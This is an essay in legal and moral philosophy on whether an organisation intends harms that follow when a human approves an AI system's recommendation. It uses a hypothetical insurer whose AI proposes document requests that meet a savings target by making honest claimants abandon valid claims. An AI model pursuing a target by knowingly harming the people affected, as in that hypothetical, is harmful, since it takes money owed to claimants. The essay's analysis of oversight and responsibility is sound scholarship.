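The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) makes a similar distinction. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, such as when the person has explicitly consented, but the organization usually still has to let them contest the decision and have a human intervene.

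Under guidance from European data protection authorities, token human involvement does not take a decision outside Article 22. Otherwise, a company could avoid the article by paying someone to press a key. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. A doctor who signs fifty denials in ten seconds would probably not meet that standard.

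A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA, a German credit agency, how it had calculated her credit score. SCHUFA replied that it only produced scores and that its clients made the decisions. But the German court that referred the case to the EU's Court of Justice had found that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer loan almost every time. In December 2023, the Court of Justice held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into a contract with someone. Otherwise the person would be left without an explanation of the score, since the bank couldn't give one and the agency wouldn't have to.

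The reasoning in SCHUFA could extend to an AI system whose recommendations a human nearly always accepts, though SCHUFA and the banks were separate companies. As with Claude Code, a high acceptance rate is ambiguous, because a reviewer may read good recommendations and agree with them. In the claims case, Article 22 would probably matter more for later decisions to refuse individual claims than for the approver's signature, which introduces a general measure.

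Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person. The Act relaxes restrictions on many automated decisions, as long as the organization provides safeguards, but keeps stricter rules for sensitive data. It lets a government minister specify by regulation what does or does not count as meaningful involvement.

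The EU's AI Act requires organizations that use high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary skills and competence, as *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) explains. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) similarly treats oversight as a problem of organizational design first and screen design second. It describes a condition called tracing, under which a system's behavior must be traceable to a human who understood it and could influence it. The approver who signs without reading could influence the insurer's system but did not understand what it was doing.

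These rules help decide whether a human made a decision, but not whether anyone intended its outcome. Suppose an approver with full authority spends an afternoon on the insurer's proposal, questions the system, sees the breakdown, and signs because the fraud controls are overdue. That is meaningful human involvement by any of these standards, but the approver does not intend the abandonment. Suppose instead that managers choose a system because it wears claimants down, and hire someone to approve its proposals at a rate of one per second. A court could find that no human really made the decisions, even though the managers intended the result.

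## Approval given after the fact

Suppose the insurer lets its AI system send the document requests as a trial from January to March, before anyone has to sign. By April, 1,000 people with valid claims have given up. The approver then reads the system's page of reasoning, agrees that the $5 million target depended on those people giving up, and signs.

An approver who signed on that basis before the trial would have intended the abandonment as a means. By April it is too late to intend it, because someone who intends an outcome works out how to reach it and changes course if the plan seems likely to fail. The approver can be pleased about what happened in February but can no longer do anything to bring it about.

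Later events sometimes change what is true of an earlier act. A striker's goal in the tenth minute becomes the winning goal when the final whistle blows, but the whistle does not change what the striker was trying to do. Later approval might likewise change whose act the trial was, or who has to answer for it, without changing anyone's aims in January. The insurer's rules cannot change those aims either. On French's 1979 theory, the April signature could make the whole trial count as the insurer's decision under those rules. But even if the rules required everyone to treat the results as intended from the start, that would not help explain why the letters went out in January.

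### Ratification in the law of agency

In agency law, which deals with people who act on behalf of others, ratification always follows the act. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, the standard American summary of this law, defines ratification as affirming someone else's earlier act, which then takes effect "as if done by an agent acting with actual authority". The Ninth Circuit quotes this definition in *Kristensen v. Credit Payment Services Inc* (2018). If a clerk orders 500 chairs on Monday without permission and the company accepts the order on Wednesday, the contract binds the company as of Monday.

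The words "as if" matter because the company still gave no permission on Monday. Suppose the supplier tried to cancel on Tuesday and the company ratified on Wednesday. DeMott reports in *Ratification* that the supplier is bound under English law, because the ratification takes effect from before the cancellation, but is free to withdraw under the Restatement. The two legal systems could hardly differ on this if ratification revealed what the company had wanted on Monday. DeMott, who was responsible for drafting the Restatement, attributes such differences to how each system balances respect for the company's consent against fairness to the supplier.

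In the United States, people can also ratify wrongs. In one of the Restatement's examples, a used-car salesperson with no authority to speak for the dealer defames a competitor on television, and the dealer congratulates the salesperson on the appearance. The dealer has ratified the defamation, even if the dealer learned of the broadcast only after it was over.

As DeMott explains, someone who ratifies a transaction becomes liable for the means the agent used. They cannot, for example, keep a contract and disown the lies that secured it. If this applied to the trial, the insurer could not accept the savings and disclaim the letters. But being liable for the letters would not mean that the insurer had chosen them.

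Ratification normally requires knowledge of the material facts. DeMott describes a Colorado case in which a lawyer settled a client's injury claim for $25,000 without permission and ran off with the money. The client recovered $25,000 from a fund for victims of dishonest lawyers. The other driver's insurer then argued that the client had ratified the settlement by keeping this money. The court held that this was not clear, because nothing the client signed had indicated that accepting the money would ratify the settlement.

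But people can choose to ratify without knowing everything, and then they bear the risk. In another of the Restatement's examples, a buyer knows that a chandelier came out of an old building, accepts it without an inspection, and so takes the risk that it needs expensive rewiring. In *Kristensen*, by contrast, a marketing firm knew that its contractor might advertise by text message, but there was no evidence that it knew the contractor was texting people illegally. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, thought marketing by text message was too ordinary to make a reasonable person investigate, so the firm had not ratified the illegal texts.

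The Ninth Circuit reached the opposite result in *Henderson v. United Student Aid Funds, Inc.* (2019), where two of the three judges held that a jury could reasonably find that USA Funds had ratified debt collectors' allegedly illegal calls. USA Funds owned student loans in default and hired a loan servicer, which hired the collectors to phone borrowers. In audits in 2000, 2009 and 2010, USA Funds found collectors calling numbers that borrowers had not agreed to be called on. It recommended corrective action, but it did not object when the same collectors stayed on, and it kept taking the payments they brought in.

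Suppose the approver signs in April without having seen the breakdown, but knows that 1,000 honest people dropped out. A reasonable person would probably ask why, and how this had affected the savings. If so, a court applying these principles might hold the insurer to the whole trial, although the approver never learned how the plan worked. The Ninth Circuit's *Ratification*, a model jury instruction, is stricter and requires full knowledge of all relevant events. The looser rule is a sensible way to allocate risk, but it makes legal ratification very different from intention, since nobody intends a means they have never thought of.

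### Ratifying what an AI system did

Probably no one can ratify an AI system's act in the legal sense. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) defines agency as a relationship between two persons. A "person" can be a company or a government, but it must be able to hold rights and owe duties. Powell explains in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents* that the Restatement's commentary rules out computer programs as agents and classes them "at present" as instruments of the people who use them.

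Ratification sometimes creates an agency relationship where none existed. The debt collectors in *Henderson* had no contract with USA Funds, but they told borrowers they were calling about its loans, and the court thought a jury could find that they had posed as its agents. The insurer's system also sends letters in the insurer's name, but on the Restatement's view a program, unlike the collectors, can't be an agent.

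This does not relieve the insurer of responsibility. If the system is an instrument, like a printer, then sending letters with it was already somebody's act. If a department head switched the system on without permission, the insurer could ratify that act. If the insurer permitted the trial, as in the example, there is nothing to ratify, because the letters were the insurer's from the first day. The April signature may confirm the decision under the insurer's own rules, and it keeps the requests going.

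Powell thinks that the Restatement's commentary considered only simple programs, and that the law should recognize systems as persons if they can cope with situations nobody planned for. The insurer could then ratify a system's unauthorized act as it could a clerk's. But approvers might seldom know enough to ratify properly. Kolt (2026), who uses agency law to analyze AI agents, lists unequal information as a main problem and warns that monitoring may not work well on systems whose decisions people can't interpret. In the claims case, the approver lacks the breakdown that the system has.

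### The decision "and the basis for it"

American civil rights law has a test for ratification that comes closer to a test of intention. James Praprotnik, an architect who worked for the city of St. Louis, successfully appealed a suspension in 1980. The city later transferred him to a mostly clerical job and then laid him off. Praprotnik sued the city and individual officials, claiming that his supervisors were retaliating for the appeal. A jury cleared the officials but found the city liable.

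Under the civil rights statute, a city is liable only if its own policy caused the harm, not merely because it employs a wrongdoer. In *City of St. Louis v. Praprotnik* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court overturned the judgment against the city. Justice O'Connor, writing for four of the eight justices who took part, said that a city is responsible for a subordinate's decision if the officials with final authority over policy approve the decision "and the basis for it".

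City officials do not delegate policymaking to a subordinate just by going along with the subordinate's decisions, because they may be assuming that the subordinate is following the city's existing policy. Failing to investigate the basis for a decision is not delegation either, especially if the decision is wrong because of a retaliatory motive or some "other unstated rationale".

The test applies to local governments, so it would not decide a case against a private insurer, but it distinguishes the approvers in the claims case quite well. Approval with reasons passes the test. Informed approval fails because, although the approver knows about the 1,000 people and approves the requests, the reasoning that links abandoned claims to the target is unstated. An approver who sees the breakdown and signs only because the fraud controls are overdue probably fails too, since they know the proposal's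 basis but don't approve of it.

Approval after the fact does not always show intention. Someone can approve reasoning as correct without adopting its aim, and a court might not notice the difference. Courts may also require less than actual knowledge. The Ninth Circuit's *Section 1983 Claim Against Local Governing Body Defendants Based on Ratification*, another model jury instruction, allows constructive knowledge, which usually means that the official should have known.

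The test also gives organizations a reason to keep their policymakers from seeing the reasoning behind decisions. Justice Brennan, who agreed with the result, objected that O'Connor's approach would let cities insulate themselves from liability for the acts of most of their real policymakers. O'Connor answered that a city is also responsible for its settled customs. If a subordinate's decisions amount to a custom that the supervisor must have been aware of, the supervisor has in effect adopted a policy. An approver who signed fifty proposals that all worked by wearing people down could therefore be treated as having adopted that practice as policy, even without reading the reasoning behind any of them.

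None of this explains how approval could apply to an act that has already happened. In *Pineda v. Hamilton Cty., Ohio*, a man alleged that a sheriff's deputy had hit him with a baton, and argued that the sheriff's office had ratified the blow by barely investigating it. The court rejected the argument because a failure to investigate after the injury could not have caused it. Repeated failures to investigate before the injury would be different, since they might have led the deputy to act as he did.

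The same reasoning applies to intention, which also has to exist before the act it guides. This suggests that a critic of the insurer should look at earlier signatures. If the insurer has approved ten trials after the fact, the people who start the eleventh can count on approval too. The first ten signatures may therefore have greatly influenced the eleventh trial, which the eleventh signature came too late to affect.

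### The crash on Mount Erebus

French thought what an organization does after a harm can make it morally responsible for it, even if nobody intended the harm. On November 28, 1979, an Air New Zealand sightseeing flight over Antarctica flew into Mount Erebus in clear air, killing all 257 people on board. The chief inspector of air accidents blamed the pilot, according to the blog SorryWatch, but a Royal Commission later blamed the airline.

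*The Principle of Responsive Adjustment in Corporate Moral Responsibility* (French, 1984) relies on the commission's findings. About six hours before takeoff, the airline had changed the route in its computer, which moved the last part of the flight path 27 miles, from open water to the mountain. Nobody told the crew. The captain had plotted the old route on a map the night before and believed the plane was over the sea. In the flat white light, the crew could not make out the slope ahead. The airline ran its flight operations by word of mouth, with no written procedure for passing on a change of route.

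French accepts that nobody at the airline intended the crash or had decided to risk one for the sake of informality. He concludes that the airline caused the crash but was not, at that point, morally responsible. Under his Principle of Responsive Adjustment, however, anyone who unintentionally causes a harm has to change the behavior that led to it. Those who refuse without a good excuse become morally responsible for the original harm. French reported in 1984 that the airline had stopped its Antarctic flights but still ran its scheduled flights in the old way and still blamed the pilot. He therefore held it responsible for the crash.

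French contrasts this with the electronics company Sharp, which advertised its microwave ovens in Australia as approved by the national standards association, which had no standards for microwave ovens. The sales manager did not know this, and company procedure did not involve asking the technical staff. After being prosecuted, Sharp had technical staff check its advertisements, and French thinks this was enough to clear it of moral responsibility.

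One could object that the airline's refusal is a new fault and doesn't show that it intended the original event. French partly agrees. He writes that "nothing subsequent to it can make it intentional at the time it happened", and he doesn't treat a refusal to change as strong evidence that the harm was intended. But he claims that a present intention can include a past act. In his example, Sebastian unintentionally gets drunk, drives onto Quincy's property and damages it. Once sober, he learns what he did and goes back to the pub to get drunk. Because he knows what happened before, he intends to get drunk *again*, and French thinks this connects him to the first episode.

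Intending to do something again doesn't show as much as French needs it to. A skier who broke a leg last winter and books another holiday intends to ski again, but not to break a leg again. Similarly, Sebastian affirms the drinking, which is very different from affirming the damage to Quincy's property. Air New Zealand likewise affirmed its habit of passing on instructions by word of mouth.

The principle also makes responsibility for an event depend on what happens long afterwards. If Air New Zealand had gone bankrupt a week after the crash, it would never have had the chance to refuse to change. Or suppose a second airline with the same habits reads the commission's report and also changes nothing. Its refusal seems about as bad as Air New Zealand's, but it has no crash to be responsible for. French could reply that people have a special duty to learn from harm they have caused, and that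 seems right. Sebastian has more reason than other drinkers to stay out of the pub. But if he goes back, it is more natural to say that he has failed in that duty than that he is now to blame for an accident that was excusable until then.

### The insurer renews the procedure

In the original version of the claims case, the approver signs in advance and believes that the savings come from catching fraud. A year later, the managers and the approver learn from a report that the procedure stopped $2 million of fraud and that 1,000 people with valid claims gave up $4 million. The managers set the same $5 million target for the coming year, and they and the approver renew the procedure to reach it.

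In the second year, the insurer's decision-makers intend the abandonment. They know they need at least 750 people with valid claims to give up, so they have a reason to refuse if a colleague now offers the phone line for honest claimants. On Ludwig's account too, the insurer could now be intentionally making people give up, because the people who give the approver authority know what they are authorizing. Renewing would not by itself show this intention. If the managers had dropped the target, set up the phone line, and kept the requests only to stop fraud, any claims honest people still abandoned would be a foreseen side effect.

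The renewal doesn't change what anyone intended in the first year. The approver signed then to save money by stopping fraud, and that remains true after the report arrives. *Pineda*'s reasoning about causes draws the same line between the two years, so only people who give up in the second year can blame the renewal for their loss.

A critic who doesn't know what the managers were thinking at the start might still treat the renewal as evidence. The strength of that evidence depends on how often innocent managers would also renew. Suppose the critic initially sees a 20% chance that the managers had counted on the abandoned claims, and thinks 90% of managers who had done so would renew. If 50% of innocent managers would also renew, the renewal raises the critic's 20% to only about 31%. If 10% would, it raises it to about 69%. These numbers are invented, but 50% may be the more realistic rate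 for innocent managers, since $4 million is hard to give up once it is in the accounts.

Records from the first year would be better evidence. If the managers were shocked by the report and argued about it for a month, they probably hadn't known. If nobody remarked on the $4 million, or the first year's budget already included it, the critic has a much stronger case.

On French's principle, the renewal would also make the insurer morally responsible for the first year's losses. His argument works better here than for the airline or for Sebastian. Air New Zealand wanted to keep its procedures but surely did not want another crash, whereas the insurer's managers renew the procedure *so that* valid claims will lapse again. They intend to repeat the harm itself, not just the habit that led to it. Even so, they intend only the second year's abandonment, which is modeled on the first year's.

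The first year's losses also differ from the crash because the insurer can still undo them by paying the 1,000 people their $4,000 each. Suppose the managers consider this and decide against it to keep the $4 million. They cannot have intended back then that these people would give up, but they now intend them to stay unpaid. Approval after the fact can therefore make the rest of a harm intended when the harm is still going on.

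The insurer might also cancel the procedure and keep the money. French's principle requires only changes that prevent a repetition, so it would apparently clear the insurer, as it cleared Sharp. Under agency law, however, if the first year had been a department head's unauthorized experiment, the insurer might well have ratified it by keeping the $4 million while knowing where it came from.

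## Whether it matters that the outcome was only foreseen

Suppose a journalist accuses the insurer of making honest people give up their claims, and the insurer replies that it expected this but did not intend it. Even if this is true, it may do little to excuse the insurer. It is reasonable to start with what ordinary people think, because the best-known experiment on side effects concerns an executive who approves someone else's plan.

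### The chairman experiment

*Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language* (Knobe, 2003) describes a survey in which 78 people in a Manhattan park each read one of two stories about the chairman of a company. In the first, a vice-president proposes a program that will increase profits but also harm the environment. The chairman says he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and just wants as much profit as he can make. He approves the program, and it harms the environment. Of the people who read this story, 82% said the chairman harmed the environment intentionally. The second story was the same except that "help" replaced "harm", and only 23% of its readers said he helped the environment intentionally.

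In both stories the chairman wants profit, expects the effect and is indifferent to it. The stories differ only in whether the effect is bad or good. Knobe found the same pattern among 42 people who read about a lieutenant who sent a squad up a hill and cared only about capturing it. When the order moved soldiers into the enemy's line of fire, 77% said the lieutenant put them there intentionally. When it moved them out of the line of fire, only 30% said he moved them intentionally. Many later studies have replicated the result.

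The chairman, like the approver in the claims case, gives informed approval to someone else's plan, so most people would probably say that the approver intentionally cost 1,000 people their money. Duff and Rozeboom would say so too. But the approver, unlike the chairman, is sorry about the people harmed, and some of the 82% may have been reacting to the chairman's callousness.

The experiment doesn't show that people think the chairman *intended* the harm. In *Intention, Intentional Action and Moral Considerations*, Knobe gave the chairman stories to 63 more people, asking some whether he acted intentionally and others whether the effect was his intention. In the harm story, 87% of the first group said he harmed the environment intentionally, but only 29% of the second said it was his intention to harm it. (In the help story, the figures were 20% and zero.) Each question went to only about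 16 people per story, so the percentages are rough, but the gap is large. Most people seem to agree with Bratman that someone can do a thing intentionally without intending to do it. So even if every juror said the approver harmed the claimants intentionally, this would not settle what the approver intended.

### Why people say "intentionally"

Knobe's first explanation was about praise and blame. On a scale from 0 to 6, people gave the chairman and the lieutenant an average of 4.8 for blame when the effect was bad, but only 1.4 for praise when it was good. Those who gave more praise or blame were more likely to call the effect intentional. So people may call a side effect intentional partly because they blame someone for it.

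*The Knobe Effect*, a review of the research, divides the rival explanations into those that appeal to our concept of intentional action and those that don't. Fred Adams and Annie Steadman offered one of the second kind. Saying that the chairman didn't harm the environment intentionally may suggest that he isn't to blame, so people might call the harm intentional merely to avoid suggesting that.

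Knobe tested this by leaving out the word "intentionally". He asked 77 people whether it sounded right to say that the chairman harmed the environment *in order to* increase profits, on a scale from -3 to +3. The average was +0.6, compared with -1 for the same sentence about helping the environment. We normally use "in order to" only for intentional acts. If a man trips on his way to the fridge, we don't say he tripped in order to get a beer. So Knobe concluded that people really do think of the harm as intentional.

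This is a fair reply to Adams and Steadman, although +0.6 is only weak agreement. It also doesn't show that the harm was an intended outcome. The sentence means that the chairman's purpose in doing something that harmed the environment was profit, not that he started the program in order to harm the environment.

In *The Folk Concept of Intentional Action*, Machery (2008) suggests that people see the harm as a cost the chairman accepts for the sake of profit, and that we ordinarily say people incur such costs intentionally. A customer who pays an extra dollar for a drink pays it intentionally, even though they only want the drink. Duff's account gives a similar result, because the harm was a reason against the program and the help was not. If either is right, people could call the harm intentional without blaming anyone.

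All these explanations predict that most people would say the approver intentionally cost the claimants their money. But if Knobe's first explanation is correct, a critic can't use that judgment to show that the approver is to blame, because people would have reached it partly by blaming the approver. Knobe also warns that the way people ordinarily use the word "intentionally" does not by itself settle what is intentional.

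### Judging someone who works with an AI

People may also judge the approver differently because the plan came from an AI system. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, April 2026) reported four studies with 1,801 participants. Participants read about a bank loan processing team made up of either two people or a person and an AI system. An audit found that the team had made a mistake, and participants divided the responsibility between the two members on a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 put it all on the person they were judging.

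In one study, the team had falsified clients' financial information, so that the clients received loans they couldn't afford. Participants gave an employee about 65 when the other team member was an AI, but only about 51 when it was a colleague. The scores were almost the same, 65 and 54, when the team had merely put the wrong numbers on some files. People even did this to themselves. When they imagined being on a team that had discriminated against loan applicants, they gave themselves 48 if they worked with an AI and 41 if they worked with a colleague. (At 48, they were still holding the AI slightly more responsible than themselves.)

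Nyilasy and colleagues think people hold the human more responsible because they see an AI as less free to act on its own. In the study that measured this perception, it accounted for a little under half of the effect. In another study, people's beliefs about how much of a mind the AI had did not explain the effect.

The insurer's approver might therefore get more of the blame than if a colleague had written the proposal. But readers of the stories don't learn which team member caused the mistake, whereas the approver knowingly signed. Participants also judged responsibility, not intention. They held the employee just as responsible for the mislabeled files as for the falsified information, though presumably few thought anyone had mislabeled the files on purpose.

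### Enoch on states and corporations

Most people could be wrong to dismiss the insurer's answer. Many philosophers think that intending a harm is worse than foreseeing it, which is partly why Bratman's two bombers have attracted so much attention. In *Intending, Foreseeing, and the State*, Enoch (2007) doubts that view in general, but argues that there are especially good reasons to reject it for states. His reasons extend to corporations. He denies only that the distinction has *intrinsic* moral significance. He thinks that if two policies do the same harm for the same benefit, one is not worse merely because the state intended the harm.

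One of his reasons is that an institution's intentions result from its design. Suppose the insurer adopts a rule that whoever signs a proposal also adopts the analysis behind it. If the insurer's rules determine what it intends, the abandonment becomes one of its means. If it then repeals the rule, the abandonment becomes a side effect again. The same number of people lose the same amount of money with or without the rule, and it is hard to believe that repealing it improves how the insurer treats them.

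This argument works best against theories that say an organization's formal rules determine its intentions. If the insurer's intention depends instead on how it would respond to an offer like the phone line for honest claimants, the insurer can't remove the intention by editing a rule. It would have to change how it behaves, and that might well matter morally.

Enoch's other main reason is that institutions could use the distinction to evade responsibility. A government that knows its policy will kill a certain number of people should not be able to dismiss those deaths by saying it was aiming at something else. The nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought even individuals could evade responsibility this way, and wanted "intention" to cover everything a person foresees. Enoch does not need to go that far, because he can accept that intending and foreseeing are different while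 denying that the difference excuses an institution.

Managers at the insurer could evade responsibility in this way by not asking how the system saves money. An individual can also avoid thinking about unpleasant facts, but an organization can assign knowledge of them to a different department.

Enoch also suspects that we often decide first whether a state is responsible, and only then attribute an intention to it. Delaney calls this backsolving. Enoch thinks we may do it with individuals too, but much more with states. If Enoch's suspicion is right, an intention attributed this way can't be an independent reason for the verdict.

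Enoch considers two ways of drawing the distinction. One depends on what the agent has in mind, and the other on whether the harm actually helps to cause the benefit. They lead to different results in the claims case, because the approver thinks of the abandonment as a side effect when it in fact helps to cause the benefit.

Enoch proposes a test against the second version. If a distinction matters morally, someone deciding what to do should be able to ask about it appropriately. An official who knows how many people will die under each policy would sound odd asking whether the deaths would help cause the benefit or merely accompany it. Enoch is less sure that the test works against the version about mental states, since people can change their intentions while thinking about them.

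But an approver could sensibly ask whether the savings depend on abandoned claims. The answer would show whether the insurer could help honest claimants and still reach its target, and whether stopping fraud was worth $6 million. Enoch can accept this, because the approver would be asking to learn about the alternatives and the benefits. It doesn't follow that a lost claim is worse when it is a means to the savings.

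Enoch thinks it still matters whether an institution foresaw a harm. In the claims case, the insurer would have a much better excuse if its system had predicted that every honest claimant would send in the documents and the insurer had no reason to doubt this. But the approver's screen showed a forecast of 1,000 abandoned claims.

### One approver and the insurer's decision

Enoch concedes that his argument gets weaker the more an institution's decision resembles one person's. The insurer might argue that this concession applies to it because the approver signs alone. That argument would be strong if the insurer were a small firm whose only owner set the target, read the proposal, made the decision and kept the savings. If the distinction between intending and foreseeing an outcome matters for people, it should matter for that firm too.

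The approver contributed much less than that owner, and someone else might have been on duty another day. The decision seems closer to an institution's than to one person's, although only one person had to sign it.

Enoch's argument is about institutions, so it does not show that an approver who only foresees the outcome is personally as bad as a colleague who signs so that honest people will give up. If the distinction between intending and foreseeing an outcome matters in private life, it may also reduce the approver's own share of blame.

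To claim that reduction based on the approver's good intentions, the insurer has to show that the approver actually made the decision. If the review was only a token, those intentions are very little evidence of how the insurer treats people.

### What an intention adds

Someone who rejects Enoch's argument can point out that intentions help to predict what an organization will do next. Suppose two insurers send claimants the same requests, and each saves $2 million by stopping fraud and $4 million because 1,000 honest people abandon their claims. The first insurer has to save $5 million and knows that it needs the abandoned claims to do so. The second only wants to stop fraud. A consumer group then publishes a guide to the forms, and the next year only 300 honest people give up at each insurer. The second insurer has no reason to respond, but the first has saved only $3.2 million, $1.8 million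 less than it needs, so it has a reason to make the forms harder.

A regulator should therefore watch the first insurer more closely. Enoch can agree, because the danger comes from what the insurer will do later. To see whether intention matters in itself, suppose instead that both insurers have done the same harm and are about to close down, so neither will do any more. Does an honest claimant at the first insurer have more to complain about than one at the second?

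Many people would say the difference matters, because the first insurer needed its claimants to give up. The philosopher Warren Quinn thought the distinction between intended and foreseen outcomes should depend on whether people's involvement serves the agent's purpose. Claimants giving up serves the first insurer's purpose, while the second insurer was only willing to tolerate it.

Writing about law, Elizabeth Anderson and Richard Pildes defend the related idea that a government's acts can express the wrong attitude towards people. A policy might insult a group even if another policy would have burdened it just as much. Enoch replies that on their very broad understanding, expressing an attitude through an action just means acting on the reasons the attitude gives. We could then assess those reasons directly, without mentioning expression.

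The claimants at the first insurer seem to have an extra complaint, but it may be about the managers. Managers at the first insurer, unlike those at the second, knew that they needed honest customers to give up. If the insurers differed only in that the first one's software relied on the abandoned claims, the extra complaint would seem much weaker. It also seems small compared with the complaint that both groups share, which is that an insurer knowingly kept their $4,000.

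### "Because of" and "in spite of"

American constitutional law distinguishes between intended and merely foreseen outcomes for institutions too. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a Massachusetts law that put qualified veterans ahead of everyone else for many state jobs. More than 98% of the state's veterans were men. Helen Feeney, who was not a veteran, did well in the civil service examinations, but on one list she ranked behind twelve male veterans, eleven of whom had lower scores. She argued that the law discriminated against women, and that the legislature must have intended this because the effect was so obvious.

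The Court ruled against Feeney, holding that a discriminatory purpose requires more than awareness of the consequences. The legislature must have chosen or reaffirmed the law at least partly "because of" its harm to women, not merely "in spite of" it. The Court accepted that an inevitable harm can support an inference that lawmakers wanted it, but thought the evidence as a whole showed a wish to help veterans. Two justices dissented, arguing that when a law so predictably shuts women out, the state should have to prove that sex played no part in the choice.

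Feeney's case does not apply to a private insurer's paperwork, but its test transfers easily. The approver signed in spite of the abandonment, while the AI system proposed the requests because of it, in the sense that reaching its target depended on the money saved. A manager who reads the breakdown and then renews the requests to reach the same target reaffirms them because of the abandonment.

The decision shows that courts can treat an institution's purpose as a meaningful question, but not that an intended harm is intrinsically worse, because courts also have practical reasons for the rule. Nearly every tax, licensing requirement or benefit affects some groups more than others, and a court that treated every foreseen difference as deliberate discrimination would have to examine a great deal of ordinary legislation. Enoch could also cite the case to illustrate his worry. The legislature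 knew roughly what its law would do to women who wanted state jobs, and its lack of a hostile purpose was enough to defeat Feeney's claim.

Other parts of the law treat foreseen harm more strictly. Someone who fires into a crowd just to enjoy the sound of the shot, knowing that it will almost certainly kill someone, can be guilty of murder even though the death was only a side effect.

### What an organization knew

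An organization can act wrongly without intending harm if it knows that its decision will hurt people and has no adequate reason for going ahead. In *Attributionist Group Agent Responsibility*, Piovarchy (2023) explains why we might blame the organization itself. He argues that an agent is blameworthy when its conduct reflects an objectionable judgment about what counts as a reason.

Piovarchy compares two imaginary companies. ACME dumps poison in a river to increase profits, knowing that it will harm villagers who drink the water. Wonka also poisons a river, but doesn't know what its waste does and has no reason to think it should check. Piovarchy blames ACME and excuses Wonka. ACME bears the villagers no ill will and may barely have thought about them, but by knowingly dumping the poison, it has in effect judged that the harm is no reason to stop.

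Neither company needs the villagers to drink the poison. The comparison depends on what each company knew, so it fits Enoch's claim that foreseen harm differs from unforeseen harm.

Piovarchy also considers companies that can't take certain reasons into account. Suppose ACME's founding documents forbid it to give up any profit for the sake of the environment. ACME might then not be responsible under List and Pettit's conditions, because it lacks the necessary control over its choices. Piovarchy thinks this result is wrong, because a villager who learned about the rule would still blame ACME, in large part for being unable to care about the harm.

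The insurer may have a defect of this kind. Its system evaluates proposals only by how much they save, so an honest claimant's loss never counts against one. If approvers may reject only unlawful proposals, nobody in the procedure can treat that loss as a reason to refuse. The insurer might argue that its procedure did not allow it to consider the claimants. On Piovarchy's view, that restriction would explain what was wrong with the insurer but would not excuse it.

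One could object that the people who designed the procedure should take all the blame. *Against Corporate Responsibility* (2024) argues similarly that members are responsible for what a group does, because they can act strategically and so control how it forms its attitudes. This is persuasive if a manager removes the breakdown from the screen to get more signatures, but less so if the procedure developed over many years and nobody foresaw what it would come to approve. Piovarchy adds that blaming people only for the original design ignores the harm the company is doing now, which is what the victims are angry about.

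His inference from ACME's knowledge to its bad judgment does not hold as a general rule. A hospital that vaccinates 100,000 people may know that a few will have serious reactions. It goes ahead because the vaccine prevents far more illness, and it can still treat each reaction as a strong reason for care. Knowing about a harm and going ahead shows indifference only if the agent gave the harm much less weight than it deserved.

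The insurer does badly by that standard. It took $4 million from honest people to stop $2 million of fraud. If it could have used the narrower procedure, which stops $1.2 million of fraud and drives nobody away, it does even worse, because the broader requests stop only $0.8 million more fraud and honest claimants lose $5 for each of those extra dollars. The insurer could also have set up a phone line for almost nothing. These criticisms apply even if nobody intended claimants to abandon their claims.

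The approver's regret may reduce their blame. Piovarchy thinks that someone who does wrong after a real inner struggle is usually less blameworthy than someone who does it enthusiastically, though the struggle doesn't excuse them. He extends this to groups, so that a government's immoral decision is often worse if every voter supported it than if only 51% did. But if a group's procedure keeps producing harmful decisions that its members oppose, the procedure may be biased, and this can make the group *more* blameworthy. An insurer whose approvers regret the AI's harmful decisions but keep approving them would be a good example.

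### Harm that passes through other people

The insurer might also say that the claimants made their own decision to give up. The approver might say that other people sent the letters, and the managers might say that the approver chose to sign. In each case, somebody else's free choice comes between the person's act and the harm.

Blomberg (2023), in *How to Be Morally Responsible for Another's Free Intentional Action*, argues that another person's free choice to carry out an act need not reduce anyone's responsibility for it. In his example, Stringer wants Mouzone dead, so he tells Omar, truthfully, that Mouzone murdered the person Omar loved, expecting Omar to take revenge. Omar freely decides to kill Mouzone and does so. Blomberg thinks that Stringer can be just as blameworthy for the killing as if he had fired the gun himself, and that Omar is fully blameworthy too, because the two don't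 have to divide a fixed amount of blame.

Blomberg argues that responsibility can extend from what we directly control to what follows from it. Stringer directly controls only the movements of his mouth, just as a gunman directly controls only the movements of his finger. We hold the gunman responsible for the death because he intended and foresaw it, and his finger movement caused it in roughly the way he expected. The same is true of Stringer's words. Blomberg sees no reason why Omar's decision can't connect Stringer to a death as a bullet connects the gunman to one. Under Anglo-American criminal law, however, a free and deliberate act by someone else generally breaks that connection.

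Unlike Stringer, the approver did not intend the outcome. Blomberg's principle covers only outcomes that a person both intends and foresees, but he adapted it from one by Carolina Sartorio that requires only foresight. On Sartorio's version, if the approver is responsible for signing, the approver is also responsible for the abandonment, because the signature caused it in a way the approver could foresee. This holds even though each claimant chose to stop.

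Someone can be responsible for an outcome without being to blame for it. Blomberg's conditions for blame include that the act was wrong and showed ill will, indifference or a lack of concern. An approver who signed reluctantly after asking about alternatives might not have shown any of these attitudes, but one who felt sorry for a moment and never asked whether the insurer could help honest claimants probably did.

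Blomberg also allows for blame when someone recklessly or negligently leads another person to do wrong. Recklessness is knowingly taking a serious risk without a good enough reason, and negligence is failing to take reasonable care. In one case he mentions, a doctor carelessly fails to tell a colleague that a treatment for premature babies has a harmful side effect, and the colleague uses it and harms a baby. The doctor is to blame, though less than someone who wanted the baby to be harmed.

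The insurer's managers could be in a similar position. They were reckless if they knew that setting a target without limits might lead an approver to sign something that hurt honest people, and negligent if they should have thought of this but didn't. Either way, they can share the blame for what the approver signed.

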